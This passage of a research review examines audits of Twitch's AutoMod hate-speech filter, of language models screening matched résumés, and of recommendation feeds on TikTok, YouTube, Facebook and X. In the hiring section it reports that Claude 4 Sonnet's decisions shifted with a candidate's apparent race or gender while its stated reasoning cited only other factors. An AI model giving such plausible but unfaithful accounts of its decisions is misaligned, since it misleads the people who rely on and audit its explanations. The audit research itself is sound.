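A filter that relies on words is also easy to evade. AutoMod stopped every message in a set built around 50 sensitive phrases, but only 42% when GPT-4o misspelled the phrases and 4% when it replaced some of their letters with asterisks. AutoMod did much better with a few notorious words, and caught nearly every disguised version of the n-word.

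The researchers also tested whether the surrounding chat affects AutoMod's decisions. They sent 100 hateful posts, and AutoMod stopped 35. When they sent the posts again with 100 harmless ones mixed in, it stopped the same 35. This is weak evidence that the surrounding chat has no effect, because the harmless posts were unrelated to the hateful ones and would have given even an attentive human moderator no reason to judge them differently. A better test would put the same ambiguous message, such as "you people are all the same", after a friendly exchange about cat owners and after an argument about immigrants.

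### Moderation services outside a platform

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found similar faults in moderation software that companies offer to websites. The researchers sent more than five million queries, based on four datasets, to two services from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. All five missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ+ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate speech, and often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

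Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems and found that their scores differed widely. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, each of the 1.3 million test sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a phrase about it, and some added a call to exclude or harm the group. The researchers named groups with both neutral terms and slurs, so they could make the same kind of substitution as in the Twitch audit, on a much larger scale. The systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender and sexual orientation than about attacks based on education, class or personal interests.

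Some of the sentences were neutral or positive, such as one that called everyone in a group "great people" but used a slur for the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated the slur as harmful anyway, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. It isn't obvious which approach is right, because the test sentences had no author.

AutoMod shares its main faults with several commercial services, so the faults probably reflect a common weakness of moderation software from that period. They were avoidable, though. When Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven language models, some of them small, the models did better than AutoMod on a balanced sample of 10,000 messages. AutoMod has to keep up with live chat, so a fair comparison would also measure speed and cost.

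Audits of commercial services leave open which model a platform uses and how it sets the threshold. The Twitch audit avoided this uncertainty by testing the live tool. The researchers also discovered the filter that acts before AutoMod, which they couldn't have found by testing a model on its own. Because Twitch publishes a policy on empowering language, they could compare the tool's decisions with the company's own rules.

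### What happens to a held message

AutoMod's decision is often not final. An active moderator might approve a harmless message within seconds, but if no moderator is present, the message might never appear. Even a short delay can matter in a live chat, where a joke about something on the screen makes little sense five minutes later. Moderators can also delete hateful messages that AutoMod misses. The audit measured neither kind of correction, so the 89.5% is not the share of such statements that Twitch users permanently lose.

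Moderation also depends on each streamer's settings. Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven* reports Twitch's figure that over 80% of channels use AutoMod, but doesn't give the levels they choose. Streamers can add their own banned words or allow phrases that AutoMod would hold. A channel about gay history might allow terms that a channel for children blocks. Shukla and colleagues also left out Smart Detection, an optional feature that learns from the decisions of a channel's moderators and might correct some of AutoMod's mistakes.

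Twitch also acts on user reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report under code of conduct* (2026), Twitch received 470,558 notices about hate speech in 2025 and took 45,368 enforcement actions under its own rules, plus 1,662 on its own initiative. The median review took less than an hour, which is quick for a suspension decision but usually too slow to keep a message out of a live chat.

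Twitch also prompts users to reconsider potentially harmful messages. Dataconomy (2024) reported on a trial of these prompts, and Digital Policy Alert describes their full introduction in 2025. The audit could not measure how many abusive messages the prompts prevent, because a script sent the test messages through the API, with no user to reconsider them.

### Isolation and its costs

The main ethical reason for using isolated channels is that abusive test messages can hurt people who see them. A viewer who reads a racist insult in a chat cannot know it is part of a study, and someone who leaves straight away might never see the explanation. Shukla and colleagues considered 43 large platforms, and separately Discord, and required one where nobody outside the team would see the messages. Reddit and Discord also offer private spaces, but neither had its own machine learning tool for detecting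 offensive text. Only the researchers read the abuse, and all of them had agreed to.

Isolation doesn't remove every ethical problem. The messages broke Twitch's rules, and Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts that sent them. To continue, the researchers created about 30 accounts, some with disposable phone numbers. They argue that such research is protected by *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 case in which a US federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime. The ruling eases the legal worry that Sandvig and colleagues had raised about scripts in 2014, but it doesn't oblige a platform to tolerate the accounts. The researchers told Twitch about their findings before publishing them. They included ways to evade AutoMod, reasoning that determined abusers already knew them.

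Isolating the test meant that the chat contained no real conversation. Nobody answered a message, reported it or knew the person who sent it. Nothing relevant was happening on the video either, although what is on screen can change a message's meaning. "Get back in the kitchen" is sexist abuse when a woman is playing chess, but may be a reasonable request when she has left a pan on the stove. The accounts were also new and had no friendly history in the channel, so the audit would not show whether Twitch treats long-standing members differently.

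Auditors could recover some of this realism without exposing unsuspecting people to harmful messages. They could recruit a streamer, moderators and viewers who agree to join a staged chat, and measure how many of AutoMod's mistakes the moderators correct. They could also test harmless messages, such as kind remarks about gay people, in ordinary channels with the streamers' permission.

### Twitch after the audit

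Shukla and colleagues don't mention a reply from Twitch. At its convention in October 2025, Twitch (2025) announced suspensions that restrict only the activity in which someone broke the rules, and a Lead Moderator role for people who manage a channel's moderation settings. It announced no change to how AutoMod detects hate speech. Gaming Careers' *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation*, an undated newsletter, describes a trial of a tool that shows streamers how their AutoMod settings would treat a phrase. The tool could help streamers notice that AutoMod holds harmless messages, but it wouldn't stop AutoMod from holding them.

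European rules provide little outside checking of AutoMod. Twitch has signed the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech. However, the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) lists it among the smaller platforms, which do not face the independent annual audits required of the largest ones. The code's first monitoring exercise, in late 2025, tested how quickly platforms reviewed reports from outside organisations, but Twitch received no relevant reports.

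Twitch could have retrained AutoMod without announcing it, so the results from January 2025 may not describe the tool in December 2026. Repeating the audit might now be easier, because Twitch's developer guide describes an API function that returns whether AutoMod would permit a message, without posting it to the chat. An auditor would first have to send a sample of messages both through the function and to the chat, because the function might not apply the earlier filter that stopped so many slurs.

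## Matched résumés given to hiring models

Discrimination is easier to define in hiring than in content moderation, where a model may be right to consider who posted a reclaimed slur. Ten years of network administration is the same experience whether the résumé says Emily or Ryan, so auditors can count any systematic difference in how a model treats the two résumés as a fault. Yet experiments using this standard have found advantages for men, women, White candidates or Black candidates, depending on the model, the task and the text around the résumé.

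### What changes when the name changes

In a matched-résumé audit, the auditor makes several versions of a résumé with the same qualifications but a different name or other identity cue. Correspondence studies use the same method to test employers instead of models. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) invented pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings and asked 14 models whether to give each candidate a phone interview. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

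Only pairs in which the model accepts one candidate and rejects the other contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, did this in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White candidate in 953 of them and only the Black candidate in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

The 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates by up to 3 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, although GPT-3.5 is the only model in the older generation.

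Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex, and that "Mrs." adds marital status. If a model rejects candidates whose names suggest a poor family, an audit could report prejudice about class as prejudice about race. Using hundreds of names per group, as Keita and colleagues did, stops one unusual name from skewing the result, but it doesn't help if most of the names in a group share the same association.

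Other cues have the same problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges also differ in prestige, so they examined the internal activity of models whose weights they could download. They used a separate set of texts to find the pattern that distinguished Black from White people, then fixed it at a neutral midpoint for every résumé. In Mistral Small, the average gap went from 7.6 points in favour of the Black colleges to about 1 point against them. This is good evidence that the model had inferred race from the college, but an auditor can't run the same check on a model that is available only through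 an API.

### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks's main experiment used about 110 real information technology résumés, with names and pronouns indicating Black or White men or women. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. The simple prompt told the model to screen candidates and answer yes or no. It also included one of four instructions against bias, because earlier studies had found that such instructions work.

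The researchers then added details that an employer might include. In the Meta version, they wrote that the company was hiring for mid-level technology jobs in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle, and they included the culture description from Meta's careers page. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for White candidates with the same résumés.

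| Instruction against bias | GPT-4o, simple | GPT-4o, Meta details | Mistral Small, simple | Mistral Small, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that discrimination is illegal | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Warning against favouring or disfavouring any group | 0.5 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Request to check for hidden assumptions | 2.3 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Long statement of fairness principles | −0.9 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 13.0 |
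| Average | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 11.6 |

Mistral Small had the largest average, at nearly 12 points. Every clear gap the details produced favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The legal reminder worked best for GPT-4o but was nearly the worst choice for Mistral Small, so an employer can't assume that an instruction tested on one model will work on another.

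Meta's page includes a passage about hiring people from varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the passage, the gaps stayed about the same size. Details about General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer nearly removed Gemini's racial gap and reduced GPT-4o's to about 4 points. The researchers then added a rule that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and wanted roughly the top 10%. Gemini's gap returned to about 7 points. GPT-4o's rose only slightly, to 4.6 points, but the model was now rejecting most candidates. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, it accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones, so a gap of about 6 points made Black candidates twice as likely to get an interview.

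The models' explanations didn't reveal any of this. In a test with a somewhat looser selective rule, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent identity, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One résumé described a long career in military technology. Claude accepted it under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience and leadership. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Both explanations sound reasonable, so an auditor who read only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

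### Whether the details made the test more valid

Some of the increase in the gap could come simply from the models accepting fewer candidates. They accepted between 68% and 96% with the simple prompt, depending on the model and instruction, and between about 30% and 87% with Meta's details. Suppose a model scores every résumé, adds the same small bonus for each Black candidate and accepts everyone above a cut-off. The bonus changes the decision only for Black candidates who would otherwise fall just below the cut-off, and few do when the model accepts nearly everyone. If scores follow a bell curve, a bonus of a fifth of a standard deviation produces a gap of 1.7 points when the model accepts 95% of White candidates, and 7.9 points when it accepts 50%.

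By the same calculation with the measured rates, a bonus large enough to explain Mistral Small's gap under the simple prompt would produce a gap of about 3.4 points at the lower acceptance rate, but the actual gap was 11.6 points. For GPT-4o, the predicted gap was 1.4 points and the actual gap was 6.6. Most of the increase therefore came from a change in how the models treated the two groups.

The larger gap still isn't necessarily the more accurate one. The longer prompts were closer to practice in some respects, since real employers have names and cultures, and many have far more applicants than interviews. But the prompts contained no detailed job description, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, and a real screening prompt would probably have one. A list of required skills might make a model rely more on qualifications and less on names. The researchers also didn't observe any employer's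 live system, with its own prompt, cut-off and other software.

The 12 points are therefore not an estimate of discrimination at Meta or anywhere else. The experiment shows that a model can pass a simple test and fail when a few ordinary details are added to the prompt, so a clean result from the simple prompt is weak evidence about an employer's system. An auditor would need to send the same matched résumés through that system to learn which prompt better predicts its behaviour.

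### Salaries instead of interviews

Keita and colleagues instead asked models to estimate salaries, and found an advantage for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

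Besides changing names, titles and pronouns, the researchers gave women warmer descriptions, such as "empathetic", and men more assertive ones, such as "decisive". To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the names, titles and pronouns, they swapped the descriptions in 300 of the résumés, putting the men's under women's names and the reverse. The table shows how much each change raised the regular recruiter's salary estimate.

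| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Men's descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

GPT-4o-mini's small negative figure could be due to chance. Without the crossed versions, an auditor might have attributed the model's whole gap to the candidate's apparent sex, although the evidence suggests the descriptions caused it. The descriptions would matter in practice if men and women present themselves this differently, but the researchers chose the words to fit stereotypes and didn't measure how often applicants use them.

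A model could favour women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them, so these results don't contradict those of Karvonen and Marks. When asked for a salary, a model may also predict what the person earns now, and women earn less on average. The two studies also used different models, cues and prompts, so the difference in task is only one possible reason that the biases ran in opposite directions.

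The direction of bias can also change outside hiring. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. If an employer's audit found that a model favoured Black candidates, a platform therefore could not assume that the same model would moderate content without bias against Black people.

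### The candidate listed first

When a model compares candidates directly, the order in which they are presented can matter as much as their gender. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people in 24 scenarios. A few scenarios were about work, such as promotions and layoffs, and others were about decisions such as mortgages and evictions. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time, so neither gender had better documents overall.

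When being chosen benefited the person, as in a promotion, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time and the first person listed 57.2% of the time. When being chosen harmed the person, as in a layoff, they picked the woman 48.7% of the time, and the order had little or no effect. An auditor who tested only promotions would therefore be misled about how the same models choose people to lay off.

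An auditor who doesn't balance the order can misread a preference for the first candidate as a preference between groups. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks the first candidate 57.2% of the time, and women come first in 80% of the pairs. It will choose women in 0.8 × 57.2% + 0.2 × 42.8% = 54.3% of cases. Rozado's design avoids this error, but balancing the order in an audit doesn't fix the employer's system. If the employer lists applicants alphabetically, those whose names come early in the alphabet will keep getting an advantage.

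Rating candidates one at a time removes the effect of order within a pair and, as with posts, may also shrink other gaps. Rozado describes an earlier study in which models chose women more often in direct comparisons but came closer to parity when rating each résumé separately.

### A gap that survived several changes

Some results are less sensitive to the prompt. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Each contained a résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. The researchers changed names, pronouns and other cues to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and gave the models a full description of the job. On average, the models rated women slightly above men, and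 Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above White ones.

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with several changes, and the same general pattern appeared each time. They reworded the prompts, removed the interview transcripts, and dropped the step in which the model first summarised the candidate. They also moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, in case the Texas district's diversity had influenced the ratings, and told the model to follow federal guidance against discrimination.

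Gaebler and colleagues converted 11 models' ratings into hiring rates in the *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*. The gaps were a few percentage points, and were largest when only the top rating led to a job. The applications were in some ways more realistic than Karvonen and Marks's prompts, since they included a job description and each applicant's own interview answers. The gaps were still smaller than the largest ones in that study, so more realism doesn't always mean more bias.

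Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* takes the stability as a sign that the gaps come from how the models were trained rather than from a particular prompt. That may be true, but all the checks used GPT-3.5, so they don't show that the other ten models are equally stable. GPT-3.5's preference was stable across several versions of one task, but it reversed, favouring White candidates, when Gao and colleagues gave the model short invented profiles and a yes-or-no question.

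Even a stable result for names does not measure all discrimination. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious cues, a statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender from the remaining text. A hiring model could ignore names and still score applicants lower for their dialect, which an audit that changed only names would not detect.

### What people do with a recommendation

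In many companies, a person makes the hiring decision with advice from a model. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested whether people correct for bias in a model's recommendations. They had online participants in the United States screen candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and 528 participants gave usable data. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four were similarly qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

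Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose a majority from one group. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them control the level of bias. The moderate bias towards White candidates copied the preferences of three real models that rank résumés. These are the results for the better-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations for White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
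|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them almost exactly. When the bias was extreme, participants resisted only a little. Biased recommendations could sway even people who thought the recommendations were poor, and an exploratory analysis found no sign that hiring experience made a difference.

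The experiment probably overstates how readily people follow a model's recommendations in real hiring. The qualified candidates were so similar that participants lost nothing by following the recommendation, and they would never have to work with the people they chose. A recruiter might overrule a model that preferred an obviously weaker candidate. But a small bias in the model has the most influence on close decisions, and human reviewers may fail to correct it there.

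A gap in a model's recommendations can therefore shrink, persist or reverse before anyone gets an interview. Suppose a model recommends 58% of Black candidates and 50% of equally qualified White candidates. If recruiters treat both groups alike, the gap in interviews is:

final gap = model's gap × (share of recommended candidates interviewed − share of other candidates interviewed)

If recruiters interview 90% of the candidates the model recommends and 10% of the others, the model's 8-point gap in favour of Black candidates becomes a gap of 8 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 6.4 points in interviews. If they interview 60% and 40%, the gap falls to 1.6 points. This formula doesn't work if the recruiters are biased. If they interview 90% of recommended White candidates, 75% of recommended Black candidates and 10% of candidates the model didn't recommend, 50% of White candidates get an interview but only about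 48% of Black candidates do. An audit of the model would correctly report an advantage for Black candidates, even though the employer's decisions put them at a disadvantage.

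## Automated accounts and real users on recommendation feeds

An auditor can test a hiring model repeatedly with the same résumé and prompt, but a recommendation feed has no such fixed input. TikTok chooses each video partly from what the account has watched before, so an auditor has to give an account a viewing history before testing its feed. The company can also change how it chooses videos at any time, so the auditor has to repeat the test later to find out whether the result still holds.

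### How a pair of accounts isolates one factor

Auditors often build that history with automated accounts. They run two new accounts at the same time and make them behave identically, except that one does something the other doesn't, such as liking videos about pets. If the feeds then differ more than chance would explain, the likes probably caused the difference.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran such pairs in January and February 2025. In each of four sessions about a day apart, every account scrolled through 250 videos on TikTok's main feed, the For You page. The researchers compared feeds by their hashtags. If two videos have ten distinct hashtags between them and share two, their similarity is 20%.

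Even two accounts that behaved identically got very different videos, with an average similarity of 10%. Across all control accounts with the same setup, similarity ranged from 2% to 28%. So if an account that liked pet videos had a feed 8% similar to its partner's, the likes might have had no effect.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a study of the controls TikTok gives its users, describes a tighter method. Researchers clone accounts from the same initial run, so the copies share a history when the test begins. Some users complain that the "Not Interested" button doesn't stop unwanted videos, and the paper notes that the button could have an effect large enough for an audit to detect but still smaller than these users expect.

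### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues examined whether earlier audits could be repeated and whether their findings still held. They mainly repeated work by Boeker and Urman (2022) and by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), which had tested how location, watching, liking and following affect the For You page. They also used a similarity measure from Mousavi and colleagues (2024). The project took five months and about nine person-months of work.

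Some of the trouble came from the original research. Boeker and Urman had published incomplete code, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked. The papers also left out details such as how long accounts watched videos in some tests. In places the method was faulty, because accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to be interested in than of other videos. That could have had the opposite effect on TikTok's recommendations from the one the researchers intended.

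TikTok had changed too. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the web page's code changed several times during the study. Accounts in one earlier audit had looked for videos about a sports event that was long over, so Mosnar and colleagues used broader interests instead, such as cats, cooking and Minecraft. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up.

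| Question | Earlier audits | Mosnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does location affect the feed? | Yes | Yes |
| What share of videos matches the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% for topics, 6% for chosen creators |
| Which action affects the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching |
| Does it matter if an account watches more than 75% of a video? | Hardly | Yes, especially if it watches the video four times |
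| How similar are the feeds of two identical accounts? | 35% | 10% |

The new result about following is doubtful. After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions taken in the mobile app appeared as expected. TikTok's recommender may never have received the accounts' follows. If so, the audit doesn't show how much following matters to people who use the app.

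The same data could also show a very large or a moderate effect of location, depending on how similarity was measured. By the strict hashtag measure, feeds from different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. By a more lenient measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States. Most of the tests used a single pair of accounts, which makes small differences hard to distinguish from chance.

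Mosnar and colleagues conclude that TikTok audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings often hold only briefly. The nine months of labour they needed are good evidence of the difficulty. Their conclusion about how long findings last is less certain, because the researchers had to change the method as well as the date. Following accounts may affect recommendations less than it did in 2022, or the earlier audits may always have underestimated the effect of watching videos. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor has to repeat the same test at intervals and record the videos TikTok recommends each time.

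Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, repeated one test every week for 27 weeks. They gave 21 phones new accounts and false locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts played up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, then played videos from the For You page for six days. Of 567 planned runs, 323 succeeded.

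Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts were more likely to see attacks on their own party (14.2% versus 5.8%). Both groups' feeds became more one-sided as the election approached, so an auditor who tested only in May would have underestimated how partisan the feeds were by November.

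The weekly design tracks change well, but it can't fully explain the difference between the parties. Eight of the 12 Democratic source channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones tended to belong to independent creators, so TikTok may have been responding partly to the difference between politicians and commentators. The researchers couldn't test whether the gap continued after the election, because TikTok increased its detection of automated accounts after 11 November.

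### Comparing scripts with real viewers

The automated accounts in Ibrahim and colleagues' study all claimed to be 22 to 24 years old, were at most a week old, and watched whatever TikTok offered. A real viewer may have years of history and skip every video of a politician within a second. Those skips affect what TikTok recommends next, so a script that never skips may get a feed that few people see.

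Scripted accounts also don't show what people would have chosen for themselves. Suppose an account trained on a real person's viewing history of far-right videos follows YouTube's recommendations, and 30% of the videos it then watches are far-right. If that person would have chosen 50% on their own, following the recommendations would have made their viewing more moderate, even though the 30% figure alone could suggest that the recommender radicalises people.

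Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built this comparison into their audit. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 sequences of 120 YouTube videos. Of these, 93 came from viewers whose news was mostly far-right and 32 from centrist viewers. For each sequence, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos, which gave them identical histories. One account then watched the person's actual next 60 videos. The others chose 60 videos by a fixed rule:

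- the first recommendation in the sidebar,
- a random one of the top 30 in the sidebar, or
- a random one of the top 15 on the homepage.

On average, the three accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the viewing history. For the account that took the first sidebar recommendation, each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003 on the study's partisanship scale. Twenty such videos would widen it by 0.06, which is three-quarters of the scale's standard deviation (0.08).

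The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube responds when someone's taste changes. Accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

This is good evidence that following YouTube's recommendations blindly would have led most of these viewers to less extreme videos. It is weaker evidence that the recommender had little effect on what they watched, because YouTube had probably recommended some of the videos in their real histories and may have introduced them to channels they later sought out themselves. The copying account therefore represents a person already exposed to the recommender, and nobody knows what that person would have watched without it.

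The replay was also imperfect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran the accounts in early 2023 on viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022, and replayed months of activity in two or three days. Their findings apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce harmful misinformation. Earlier critics may have been right about the old recommender, but outsiders can't rebuild it to check.

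Researchers can also let people choose from recommendations that the researchers control. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants watched or skipped a YouTube video and then picked the next from four options, for up to five videos. Some participants got three options from the same political side as the last video and one from the other, while others got two of each. The effects on polarisation were limited, but an experiment with a few videos in one sitting can't measure the effects of months of recommendations.

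### The Facebook experiment and its control group

Researchers can measure how a feed affects people over a longer time by randomly assigning real users to different versions of it. Guess and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram with Meta, which owns both. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some consenting users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* says that some people had proposed chronological feeds to reduce polarisation.

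Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. These results seemed to show that the algorithm was largely not to blame for political division, and even that it protected users from misinformation.

But the control group's feed had been altered. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election.

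A rough calculation shows why this matters. Guess and colleagues reported that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so if the chronological share is 100, the algorithmic share is 59.1. The drop covered about 51 of the experiment's 91 days, or 56% of the time. If the emergency measures caused all of it, they lowered the average algorithmic share by 0.56 × 24%, or about 13%:

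usual algorithmic share = 59.1 ÷ (1 − 0.13) ≈ 68

The usual algorithm would then have shown 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%. The true figure could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and, as Bagchi and colleagues note, a surge of election misinformation may have masked part of the measures' effect.

The control feed also changed during the experiment. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 12 measures made public by a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write. Under one, Facebook showed posts less often if they contained keywords linked to claims of voter fraud. Meta ended that measure on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment finished, and brought it back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

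According to Jackson, the original authors stand by their methods and results, and say they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They did write in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The later *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

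Random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, so the experiment is a sound test of the feed that Facebook ran that autumn. But readers can't learn from a general warning about other ranking systems that Facebook's own system had already changed, and they would naturally take the results to describe Facebook in an ordinary month. It is unknown how the measures affected the findings on political attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms, which would let researchers analyse the periods before and after each change separately.

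### Experiments on X

Three more recent experiments did not need a platform's cooperation. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), researchers paid users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used browser extensions to rearrange posts before participants saw them.

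| Study | Participants | Change to the feed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, 7 weeks in 2023 | Algorithm switched on | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| | | Algorithm switched off | No detectable change in those views |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 10 days in 2024 | Fewer hostile political posts | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
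| | | More hostile political posts | Feelings 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit, 6 months in 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Polarisation index 0.03 standard deviations lower |

The degrees come from a scale on which people rate their feelings from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile.

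Gauthier and colleagues' experiment may explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes. About a quarter of the participants started on the chronological feed. Those who switched from it to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The attitudes of participants who switched the other way hardly changed. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and people who had switched to it began following more of them. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

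Turning the algorithm off doesn't return people to the feed they would have had without it. The same could be true of YouTube viewers who go looking for channels they first found through a recommendation.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently because of their personalities, which could also explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics didn't change the result, however. About 85% of participants reported mostly or always keeping to their assigned feed. The algorithm had no detectable effect on party allegiance or on feelings towards the other party.

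Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on those feelings, but they tested a different change. Their extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, then moved those posts down the feed or added more of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The experiment shows that these posts affect people, but not how much X's own algorithm contributes. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the 2.1-degree change.

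Stray and colleagues followed people for much longer. Some of their five rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. Combined, the rankings reduced the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Participants spent about 20 seconds more per day on X, but less time on Facebook and Reddit, and reported slightly fewer good experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also scrolled on their phones still saw the ordinary feed there.

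Scripted accounts could not have produced any of these findings, because scripts have no opinions of Ukraine's president that could change, and they follow activists only if a researcher programs them to. They are still useful for other questions, such as whether liking or watching has more influence on a feed, because an auditor can make two scripts differ only in that action, which would be very hard to arrange with people.

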